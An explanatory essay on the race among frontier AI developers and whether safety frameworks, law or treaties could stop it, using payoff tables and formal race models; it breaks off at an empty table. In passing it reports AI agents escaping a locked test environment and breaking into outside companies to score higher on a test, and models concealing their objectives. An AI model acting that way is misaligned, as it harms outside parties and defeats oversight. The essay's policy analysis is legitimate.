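# The race among frontier AI developers, and whether safety frameworks or law can stop it short of dangerous capability

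## Why AI developers race and what could stop them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 the leading ones are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek compete with them. Each gains by releasing a more capable model before its rivals do, and some of these models may become capable of catastrophic harm. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Whether anything could make the companies stop in time depends first on what they gain by continuing.

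### What the companies compete for

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start their own company because they doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely. The two have competed closely since Claude came out in 2023, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was $81 billion on October 31, 2026, up $10 billion from a month earlier, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's at about $50 billion at the end of November. The two companies count revenue differently, so these totals are only roughly comparable. OpenAI fell behind Anthropic on some measures early in the year, then regained ground with new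 models and steep price cuts, according to World Journal's *OpenAI單季營收首破100億美元 虧損率有收斂跡象*.

AI developers also compete for capital and computing power. In November, Anthropic sold $93.5 billion of shares to the public, and a private sale to seven companies brought the total to $119.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Google was one of the seven, so it is both Anthropic's rival and its shareholder. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

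Developers may gain even more from models that do most of the work of building their successors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that building such models is the core of its business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not succeed.

### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is a model ability that could cause or enable catastrophe. Sometimes the worry is misuse. For example, a model might guide novices through making a biological weapon, so that many people could do what only a few experts can do today.

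In other cases the worry is loss of control, where the model itself acts in ways its developer did not intend and cannot stop. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. Axios reported that they then broke into the systems of at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. No catastrophe followed, but an agent that could do the same against much stronger defenses, and conceal it, might cause one.

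The companies themselves treat such outcomes as possible. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

### Who pays for delay and who pays for harm

A company that holds back a model for three months bears the full cost of the delay. Customers may move to a rival, and the company must still pay its bills. Anthropic has signed cloud computing contracts worth around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Mowshowitz quotes. If the company releases the model early and someone uses it to cause a disaster, most of the loss falls on people who are neither its customers nor its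 shareholders.

A hypothetical case shows how far a company's interests can diverge from the world's. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, about what investors thought Anthropic was worth at its listing. Skipping some months of testing would add $20 billion to its expected profit, but also add a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $15 billion. On average, skipping the tests leaves the company at least $5 billion better off and the world as a whole $80 billion worse off.

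Most industries have ways of closing this gap. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, name three ordinary incentives for caution: customers, liability and regulation. They think these are the most likely reason drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not compete by cutting safety to a minimum, but that each may be weak for AI.

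Customers reward safe products only if they can recognize them. A buyer cannot inspect a large neural network for hidden faults, and waiting to see which products fail is a poor test when the first failure could be irreversible. Even the developer may not know whether its model is safe. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they behave "may decline as a result".

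Liability law makes a company pay for the damage it does, but a court can collect only what the company and its insurers have. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are also too diffuse to attribute to one developer.

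Regulation's great advantage over a lawsuit is that it can work before the harm occurs. But it needs officials who understand the technology in detail and can keep up with it. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so countries may compete to offer lighter rules, and that badly designed rules can increase the risk.

One questionable assumption in this argument is that being first is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, because a company that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many markets latecomers have done better. OpenAI's recovery in 2026 suggests that a lead in AI can be short. That weakens the case that one company can win decisively, but companies are still under pressure to race, because one whose lead lasts only months has to keep advancing to hold it.

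The other assumption is that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues adopt it as a worst case, but they do not believe it and worry that repeating it could help make it true. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), Delaware law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty gives directors room to accept a loss for the sake of safety, but it does not reduce what a rival gains when they do. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

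### Two versions of the race

When one company cuts its safety work to move faster, it worsens its rivals' prospects and gives them a reason to do the same. This is a race to the bottom, in which each company drops caution because the others do. Whether the companies could end the race by agreement depends on what each of them most wants, as small payoff tables can show.

Suppose companies A and B are both close to a dangerous capability. Each can stop until safeguards are ready, or race ahead. The numbers are hypothetical, higher is better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

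| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 3 by stopping and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by stopping and 1 by racing. A therefore gets one more point by racing, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by stopping. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop achieves nothing here, since each company does best by breaking its promise while the other keeps to it.

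The payoffs so far leave out catastrophe. Suppose each company expects to lose 2 points if either races, because a disaster would hurt both, whichever caused it. Governments might shut down the whole industry, and in the worst case the disaster would kill people, including the companies' executives. The new table subtracts 2 from every payoff except those where both stop.

| | B stops | B races |
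|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Now A prefers to stop if B stops (3 against 2) and to race if B races (−1 against −2). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Both companies want both to stop, and once they have, neither would start racing again. But they can still end up racing just because each doubts that the other will stop.

If A puts the chance that B stops at *p*, stopping is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*), so stopping is better when *p* is above one half. More generally, if each company expects to lose *L* points whenever anyone races, stopping is better for A when *p* is above 1/*L*. A company that expects to lose 5 points needs to be only just over 20 percent confident that its rival will stop. One that expects to lose 1 point or less will race however much it trusts the other,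 as in the prisoner's dilemma. Additional rivals make the required confidence harder to reach. A company that is 80 percent sure of each of four rivals, and judges them independently, is only 41 percent sure that all four will stop.

The remedies differ between the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs. A fine of more than 1 point on any company that races would do this, because stopping would then be the better choice whatever the rival does. A fine would also work in the assurance game, but the companies could manage without one if they had good reason to believe each other, for instance because outside inspectors could check that both had stopped. More generally, Askell and colleagues point out that every change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the assurance game, but not the other way round.

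It is hard to tell which table describes the frontier developers. Axios called their position a classic prisoner's dilemma, but people who say they would slow down if everyone did are describing the preferences in the second table. Their statements are weak evidence, because a company that meant to race regardless would also want its rivals to think it was ready to stop. The companies' preferences may also differ. If B's leaders think the danger is slight, B will race whatever A does, and A will race too because it knows this, no matter how frightened its own leaders are.

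Cooperation is more likely when companies release one model after another, because they can respond to a broken promise in the next round. Askell and colleagues note that this can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt. Repetition would stop helping if one company could pull so far ahead in a single step that later rounds didn't matter, which is most likely to happen through models that build their own successors. The tables also don't show that caution comes in degrees, that a company can neglect safety without deciding to, or that rivals may disagree in good faith about whether someone has broken an agreement. Formal race models account for some of these complications.

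### What a commitment to stop looks like

The usual way to make "stop before it is dangerous" precise enough to act on is an if-then commitment. The developer promises not to proceed without safeguard Y if a model can do X. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example about weapons.

The developer first names the capability that triggers the commitment, in this case the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer then tests the model for it. The cheap tests are questions about chemistry and biology, and a model that does badly on them is probably a poor substitute for an expert. More expensive tests might ask volunteers to do comparable laboratory work with a harmless substitute, with and without the model's help. Since even these tests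 are easier than the real task, and testers may not draw out everything a model can do, the developer should set the trigger somewhat below the dangerous level of capability.

If a model reaches the trigger, its developer must reliably prevent determined users from getting the advice out of it, and must make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

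Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Those who think it is decades away lose little beyond what they spend on testing. But someone has to write the trigger down in time. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that conditions a careful person might have written in 2020, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' aims, have since been met, and that companies should now pause as though they had made the promise. A company isn't bound by a promise it never made, and even a written promise doesn't change the payoffs in the first table, where a company that reaches its trigger still gains a point by ignoring it.

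Four main things could still make the company keep its word. The company can try to bind itself through a safety framework, a published policy that links capability thresholds (ability levels set in advance) to safeguards. It can agree with its rivals to stop together, which might be enough if the second table is the right one. Lawmakers can require the stop and punish companies that carry on, which would change the payoffs in the first table. Insiders can refuse to continue or tell outsiders what is happening. Nobody can enforce a threshold without knowing that a model has crossed it, and the employees who run the tests will usually know first.

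## Four views on what would make companies stop

Close observers of the frontier developers disagree about which of these forces could stop them. Some expect companies to restrain themselves and lead their rivals to do the same. Others trust only binding law, and a third group trusts only a halt that states enforce on one another. A fourth group thinks slowing down would be a worse mistake than continuing. The groups overlap; the best-known advocates of voluntary restraint, for example, also want laws.

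### Companies can restrain themselves and pull others along

Holden Karnofsky wrote the Carnegie Endowment paper on if-then commitments. He had helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Since January 2025 he has worked at Anthropic, mainly on its safety framework, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky assumes that governments currently lack the will to slow AI as much as safety might require. He therefore looks for the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". A published commitment gives a company's staff a target that would be embarrassing to miss. It also gives lawmakers a working practice to copy, and he has found them much more willing to require what companies already do than what nobody has tried. In the Carnegie paper, he expected a year or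 two of voluntary commitments, then formal standards and outside audits, and finally regulation stricter than companies would choose for themselves.

Karnofsky's best example is Anthropic's work against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. Anthropic's framework called for strong protection against jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons. Researchers had to build programs that screen conversations, and engineers had to run those programs cheaply inside the products. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and made sure partners selling the model used the same programs. Karnofsky believes these busy departments would not have given the work priority without the framework. He is less sure that the result justified the effort.

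Harder targets had the opposite effect. The framework implied that Anthropic would have to protect its later models against theft by states, and Karnofsky saw no way to do that in about two years without pausing development or nearly pausing it. He noticed pressure inside the company to conclude that its models had not reached the threshold. He led the February 2026 revision, which dropped the implied promise to pause even if other developers did not.

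Karnofsky, the main advocate of if-then commitments, writes that no frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of such a commitment, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He therefore doubts that the situation is even a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would prefer a joint stop to a race.

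Karnofsky can imagine changing his mind. If an industry-wide pause looked possible, he would not want Anthropic to continue with high-risk models, and he accepts that pausing alone to raise the alarm might one day be the best option. The difficulty is what he calls the "grey zone", in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot show that it is high either. Anthropic tightened its protections against weapons misuse in May 2025 because it had reached that point. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky fears that outsiders would see a pause in the grey zone as a false alarm.

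Dario Amodei expects a company's good example to achieve more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the danger from AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, so its probability is not fixed. A careful company can therefore reduce the risk from everyone's models if its practices spread. He calls this a "race to the top", meaning that one company's safer practice pushes others to match it, not that companies should hurry to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

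Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He has sometimes seen customers and the media apply the same kind of pressure.

This is Amodei's recollection, but it is plausible for practices that recruits can see and rivals can copy easily, such as publishing a risk report. Stopping is a much harder case because, in the prisoner's dilemma table, a rival gains a point by racing, so the recruits it would win by stopping would have to be worth more than that point. Many employees do care about the issue, and the July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has grown to 1,386 signatures. But its signers asked for government help,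 which suggests they do not expect pressure from staff to be enough.

Amodei admits to a "real tension" in his strategy. A company has more influence on its rivals when it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

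In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. He recalls that a slowdown made little sense to him in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He compares the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over computers across the internet. His plan asks companies and governments to act together, so he evidently no longer expects setting a good example to be enough.

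### Only binding law will hold

Amodei has said he is "deeply uncomfortable" with AI companies governing themselves, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). METR, then called ARC Evals, had the same worry when it proposed safety frameworks in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". METR edited the passage a month later, after readers objected that it might seem to present frameworks as a good substitute for regulation.

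One of METR's concerns was that frameworks could increase the danger if careful companies paused while careless ones rushed ahead. METR therefore suggested a competitor clause, which would make a company's duties depend on what its rivals do. A company that had exhausted every other way of preventing the danger from its rivals could continue, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. The clause protects a careful company's position, but it also removes the requirement to stop in the conditions that a race creates. A law that covers every competitor does not need such an exception, at least within one country.

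Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind safety frameworks, made the case for law in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He doubted that every company would adopt a framework or that outsiders would oversee the companies adequately, and he thought the public should demand more safety than developers would volunteer. He wrote that governments that shared his view of the danger would already be making developers add protections before training larger models, or limiting how fast training compute could grow.

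Christiano estimated that very good frameworks, effectively implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. He explained to a skeptical reader that this estimate assumed international coordination to regulate AI, not self-regulation alone. He also thought it reasonable to complain that companies causing even a 1 percent risk of extinction were not behaving responsibly.

His support for voluntary frameworks depended on his expectation that they would make regulation easier, and he wrote that he would have "significant reservations" if he thought they made it harder. That expectation looks about half right so far. By February 2026, according to Karnofsky, much of the most promising legislation amounted to requiring companies to have some such policy, but nobody had come close to passing a law that demanded specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

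Other supporters of regulation put less trust in the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, responds to Amodei's September essay. He believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that Amodei's concern has not been strong enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He mainly criticizes Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit those supervisors only because the government requires it and backs the requirement with heavy fines.

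He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job at the company, and one who earns the same will depend on the company's backers. Karpf expects the arrangement to resemble that of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

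Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) gives another precedent, in which pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max. Both cases show that self-policing fails under competition. But they also complicate the view they are meant to support, because they show that a legal duty achieves little when the company chooses its inspector or does the inspecting itself. American law already required Enron to have an auditor, and a federal agency had certified the 737 Max after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own staff. Congress responded to Enron by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies.

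People who rely on law predict that companies will weaken or abandon their promises when keeping them requires a large enough sacrifice. If a company kept a promise for years at great sacrifice, though nobody could force it to, that would be good evidence against this view. Their approach also depends on governments acting in time. In 2023, Christiano thought that a sufficiently competent state would have regulated immediately.

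### Only a halt enforced between states will do

A national law cannot stop a developer in another country. That matters most to people who think a developer's care makes little difference to the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers train AI systems without being able to choose the goals that result. They argue that if anyone used methods like today's to build a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, it would pursue goals with no place for humanity and would win any conflict. If they are right, the outcome would be the same whichever company or country built it first, and however many tests the developer ran beforehand.

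They want a treaty. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialized chips, which few factories can make, so states could put the chips under international monitoring and forbid further progress toward superintelligence. States would have to be willing to use force to uphold the ban. PauseAI, a campaign group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, also wants a treaty, but describes its aim as a pause on training the most powerful general systems. The pause would last until developers knew how to build such systems safely and societies could keep them under democratic control.

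Until about 2023, when ChatGPT alerted the public, most people concerned with AI safety thought a global pause had little chance, according to the writer Scott Alexander in *Against SURA* (2026). Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that not building dangerous AI was an obvious option that deserved at least some consideration.

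The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues for a pause without assuming that superintelligence is certain to kill everyone. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. They disagree partly about how low the risk should go, but mostly about how hard the technical problem is.

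Advocates of a halt have long accused the people who write safety frameworks of providing cover for the race. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, made this accusation with a co-author in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They claimed that many safety researchers privately thought all progress toward human-level AI should stop, but publicly endorsed scaling policies because these seemed more achievable. This, they argued, led politicians to conclude that there was an acceptable way to continue. They named Christiano in particular, and accused the companies of using his policies to "safety-wash" their work on ever more capable models.

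The accusation of dishonesty is weak. As one reader replied, a person who would like a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 without lying. Christiano also wrote the same month that a global, effectively enforced pause that included hardware would reduce the risk more than even very good frameworks. He argued for frameworks instead because he thought such a pause would be hard to achieve and very costly.

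The complaint about the effect on outsiders has held up better. Christiano himself worried that the word "responsible" could give a false sense of security. Karnofsky conceded in 2026 that people had easily come to believe that Anthropic had committed to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A reader replying to his LessWrong post recalled Anthropic employees describing the framework as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. So for more than two years, some people believed Anthropic had committed to a pause that those who revised the policy never thought wise. Yudkowsky wrote after the revision that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever had the slightest faith in the policy, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

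Supporters of a treaty disagree about what a single company should do before one exists. Alexander opposes telling companies to stop alone. He argues that if race dynamics continue, the world's best remaining chance is for careful companies to be ahead and use their lead for safety research at the last moment, which a company that had already stopped could not do. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving responds in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a pause need not be permanent. A company could stop its capabilities work, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume if no other company followed. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that the burden of proof is on those who continue, because anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

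The prisoner's dilemma table gives a rough idea of what a company would lose by trying Irving's kind of pause. If both companies are racing, each gets 1 point a round. If A pauses for one round and B does not, A gets 0 instead of 1. If B then joins the pause, A gets 3 points in each later round instead of 1. With ten rounds to come, the gain is 20 points, so the attempt is worthwhile if A sees more than a 5 percent chance that B will follow. With only one round to come, the chance has to be above 50 percent. The calculation supports Irving if companies pause early, and Alexander if a lead lost for one round is lost for good.

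### Slowing is the greater mistake

Delay also harms people if AI would have cured their diseases. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and called such preventable deaths "a form of murder". Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, agrees about the size of the benefits.

Large benefits from advanced AI are not enough on their own to rule out a slowdown. Suppose that advanced AI would save a million lives a year and that a slowdown would delay it by six months. The delay would lead to 500,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the slowdown would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 16,000. Opponents of slowing therefore have to argue that the danger is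 remote or that slowing would not reduce it, and they argue both.

David Sacks was the White House adviser on AI until March 2026 and chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers. In a May 2025 podcast quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called loss of control and widespread job losses legitimate worries but said that companies had hyped them far beyond the evidence. Andreessen asked what observation would show the predictions of doom to be false. Such questions are fair, and if-then commitments partly answer them by stating in advance what a test would have to show.

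Sacks also expects slowing to give China the advantage. He told CBS News in September 2026 that if the United States paused all development, "they will race ahead", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* (2026). The economist Tyler Cowen similarly argued on his blog *Marginal Revolution* in 2023 that AI might extend American leadership. He also argued that nobody can forecast the effects of so large a change, and that every specific story of disaster is therefore unlikely.

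In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), Cowen added a reason to expect less upheaval. Sectors whose productivity grows slowly tend to take up a growing share of the economy. Many of them are inefficient, and the government runs or subsidizes many, so he expects them to adopt AI late and use it badly. This gives people more time to adapt, but it weakens the argument that delay sacrifices benefits, because a hospital that takes years to adopt existing models loses little if the next one arrives six months late. Slow adoption also offers little protection against catastrophe, since the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment could do so without the rest of the economy adopting AI.

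A third objection, from Sacks, is that advanced AI is too powerful to centralize and that federal approval of models would centralize it. In November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), he predicted that regulators would withhold approval until companies suppressed whatever officials regarded as misinformation. His evidence is the government's pressure on social media companies during the pandemic. The prediction bears more on how much discretion a regulator should have than on whether anyone should be able to stop a dangerous model.

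Sacks does not oppose voluntary restraint. When Amodei called for pacing, Sacks told him and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to "go ahead", according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* (2026). He wrote that their two companies set the frontier, so they can slow it without asking anyone. He expects commercial motives to be enough, because a company whose product enables a damaging cyberattack faces huge liability, and customers avoid unpredictable models. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe has chosen a similar route, with strict product liability rules that start on December 9, 2026.

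This may work for harms of ordinary size, but it is much less convincing for catastrophes too large for a company and its insurers to pay for. And if two companies slow down while a third does not, the third can take their customers, which is the problem that led companies to ask for common rules.

Evidence of danger has so far made Sacks more favorable to caution by companies, but not to regulation. He has said that a company should slow down if its unreleased models are dangerous enough to justify it, and that it should not build a technology it cannot control. After the break-in at Hugging Face, he granted that OpenAI and Anthropic had good reason to trade some power for reliability, but he still described the public reaction as a panic.

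### Whether safety rules protect the leading companies

Some people on both sides of the argument about slowing suspect that AI companies want regulation for their own benefit. Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its largest firms, bends regulation to serve its own interests. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He reasons that a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can afford tests, audits and lawyers, and a start-up cannot. He also expects a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices where drivers queue for licenses, to delay models while China moves ahead.

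Andreessen's version can hold even if everyone is sincere. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he borrows a story about the American ban on alcohol, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because it created their market. In his view, even Baptists who are right provide cover for bootleggers. He argues that the same thing happened after the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress passed a law to restrain the big banks and the banks ended up larger.

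Karpf wants more regulation than Sacks does, but shares his suspicion. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require its rivals to adopt tests and audits that it already carries out. He wants legislators to write the rules without industry influence, and regulators to use their existing powers more. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* (2026) raises a related worry, that a standards body run by the companies could head off stricter laws.

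*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticized him on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the frontier companies and favor their smaller competitors. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training spending, or apply only to the most capable models. Anthropic also has outside defenders, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

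Exemptions are a good answer only if the threshold is right and stays right. In October 2026 Sacks criticized a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treats any model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Sacks said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point about fixed thresholds, since computing gets cheaper every year and a threshold that covers only a few very large companies today will cover small ones later. A law could avoid this by raising the threshold regularly, or by also exempting companies below a certain revenue.

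Kahn doubts that regulation does much to reduce competition. He writes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, though they have to obey more rules than AI companies faced until recently. Large chains do comply more easily, but the public is better off with food safety rules than without. The comparison slightly understates the risk to competition in AI, because a restaurant costs far less to open than a frontier developer, and another barrier does more harm in an industry with only a handful of firms. But the cost of chips already keeps almost everyone out of that industry, which weakens the charge of regulatory capture.

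Evidence of regulatory capture would affect who should write the rules and whom they should cover, but it would not show that the dangers are imaginary. Andreessen himself says the arguments need an answer on their merits.

### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Some of the dispute is about values, such as how much risk of extinction a faster cure for cancer could justify. Much of it, though, turns on questions that evidence could help to answer:

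- **Would rivals follow a company that stopped?** Amodei has seen them copy cheaper practices. Karnofsky expects some of them to take advantage of a pause.
- **Do companies keep safety promises that have become expensive?** Those who rely on law or on a treaty predict that they will not, unless someone can compel them.
- **Can tests show that a model is dangerous early enough, and clearly enough, to justify stopping?** If Karnofsky's grey zone is wide, a threshold will be hard to enforce for a government as well as for a company.
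- **Can rival companies agree to slow down and check that the others have done so?** Sacks thinks that the leaders could simply start. Amodei thinks that they need the government's help.
- **Can a law stop a frontier developer without merely protecting the largest ones?** Karpf and Sacks both distrust rules that Anthropic has proposed, but only Sacks concludes that there should be no approval of models.
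- **Would liability and pressure from employees and customers be enough?** Sacks relies on lawsuits and customers, and Amodei's race to the top needs recruits who care about safety.
- **How much extra time does safety work need?** Amodei hopes to do a great deal with a year or two, and Lifland thinks that very low risk will take many years.
- **What would China do if American companies slowed down?** Sacks is confident that it would race ahead, while Lifland wants to pause first and find out.

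## What models and an experiment say about racing and stopping

Several of these questions depend on incentives, which formal models can help analyze. A model can show when a company that cares only about its own profits would stop, and which changes would make it stop sooner, but not how dangerous AI is. In the payoff tables, companies A and B made a single choice between stopping and racing. In other models, companies decide how much caution to give up and respond to what they see their rivals do.

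### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is equally likely to be any number between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* of the winning team, and otherwise causes a disaster.

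A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When µ is larger, skill matters more, so a team gains less by cutting safety.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, in which researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se* more to the team than a win by an equally careful rival, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won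 anyway, lowering its safety only makes its AI more dangerous, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/*n*.

The teams settle on a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), where the gain equals the loss, or on complete safety if that number is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning each team does as well as it can given what the others do. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, safety is 1/*n*, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

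If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends only on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. These values are equal at *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader were any safer, the second team would do better by overtaking it. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore has a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are one third apart on average, so the average risk with two teams is 67 percent.

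The formulas give these risks of disaster at µ = 1:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
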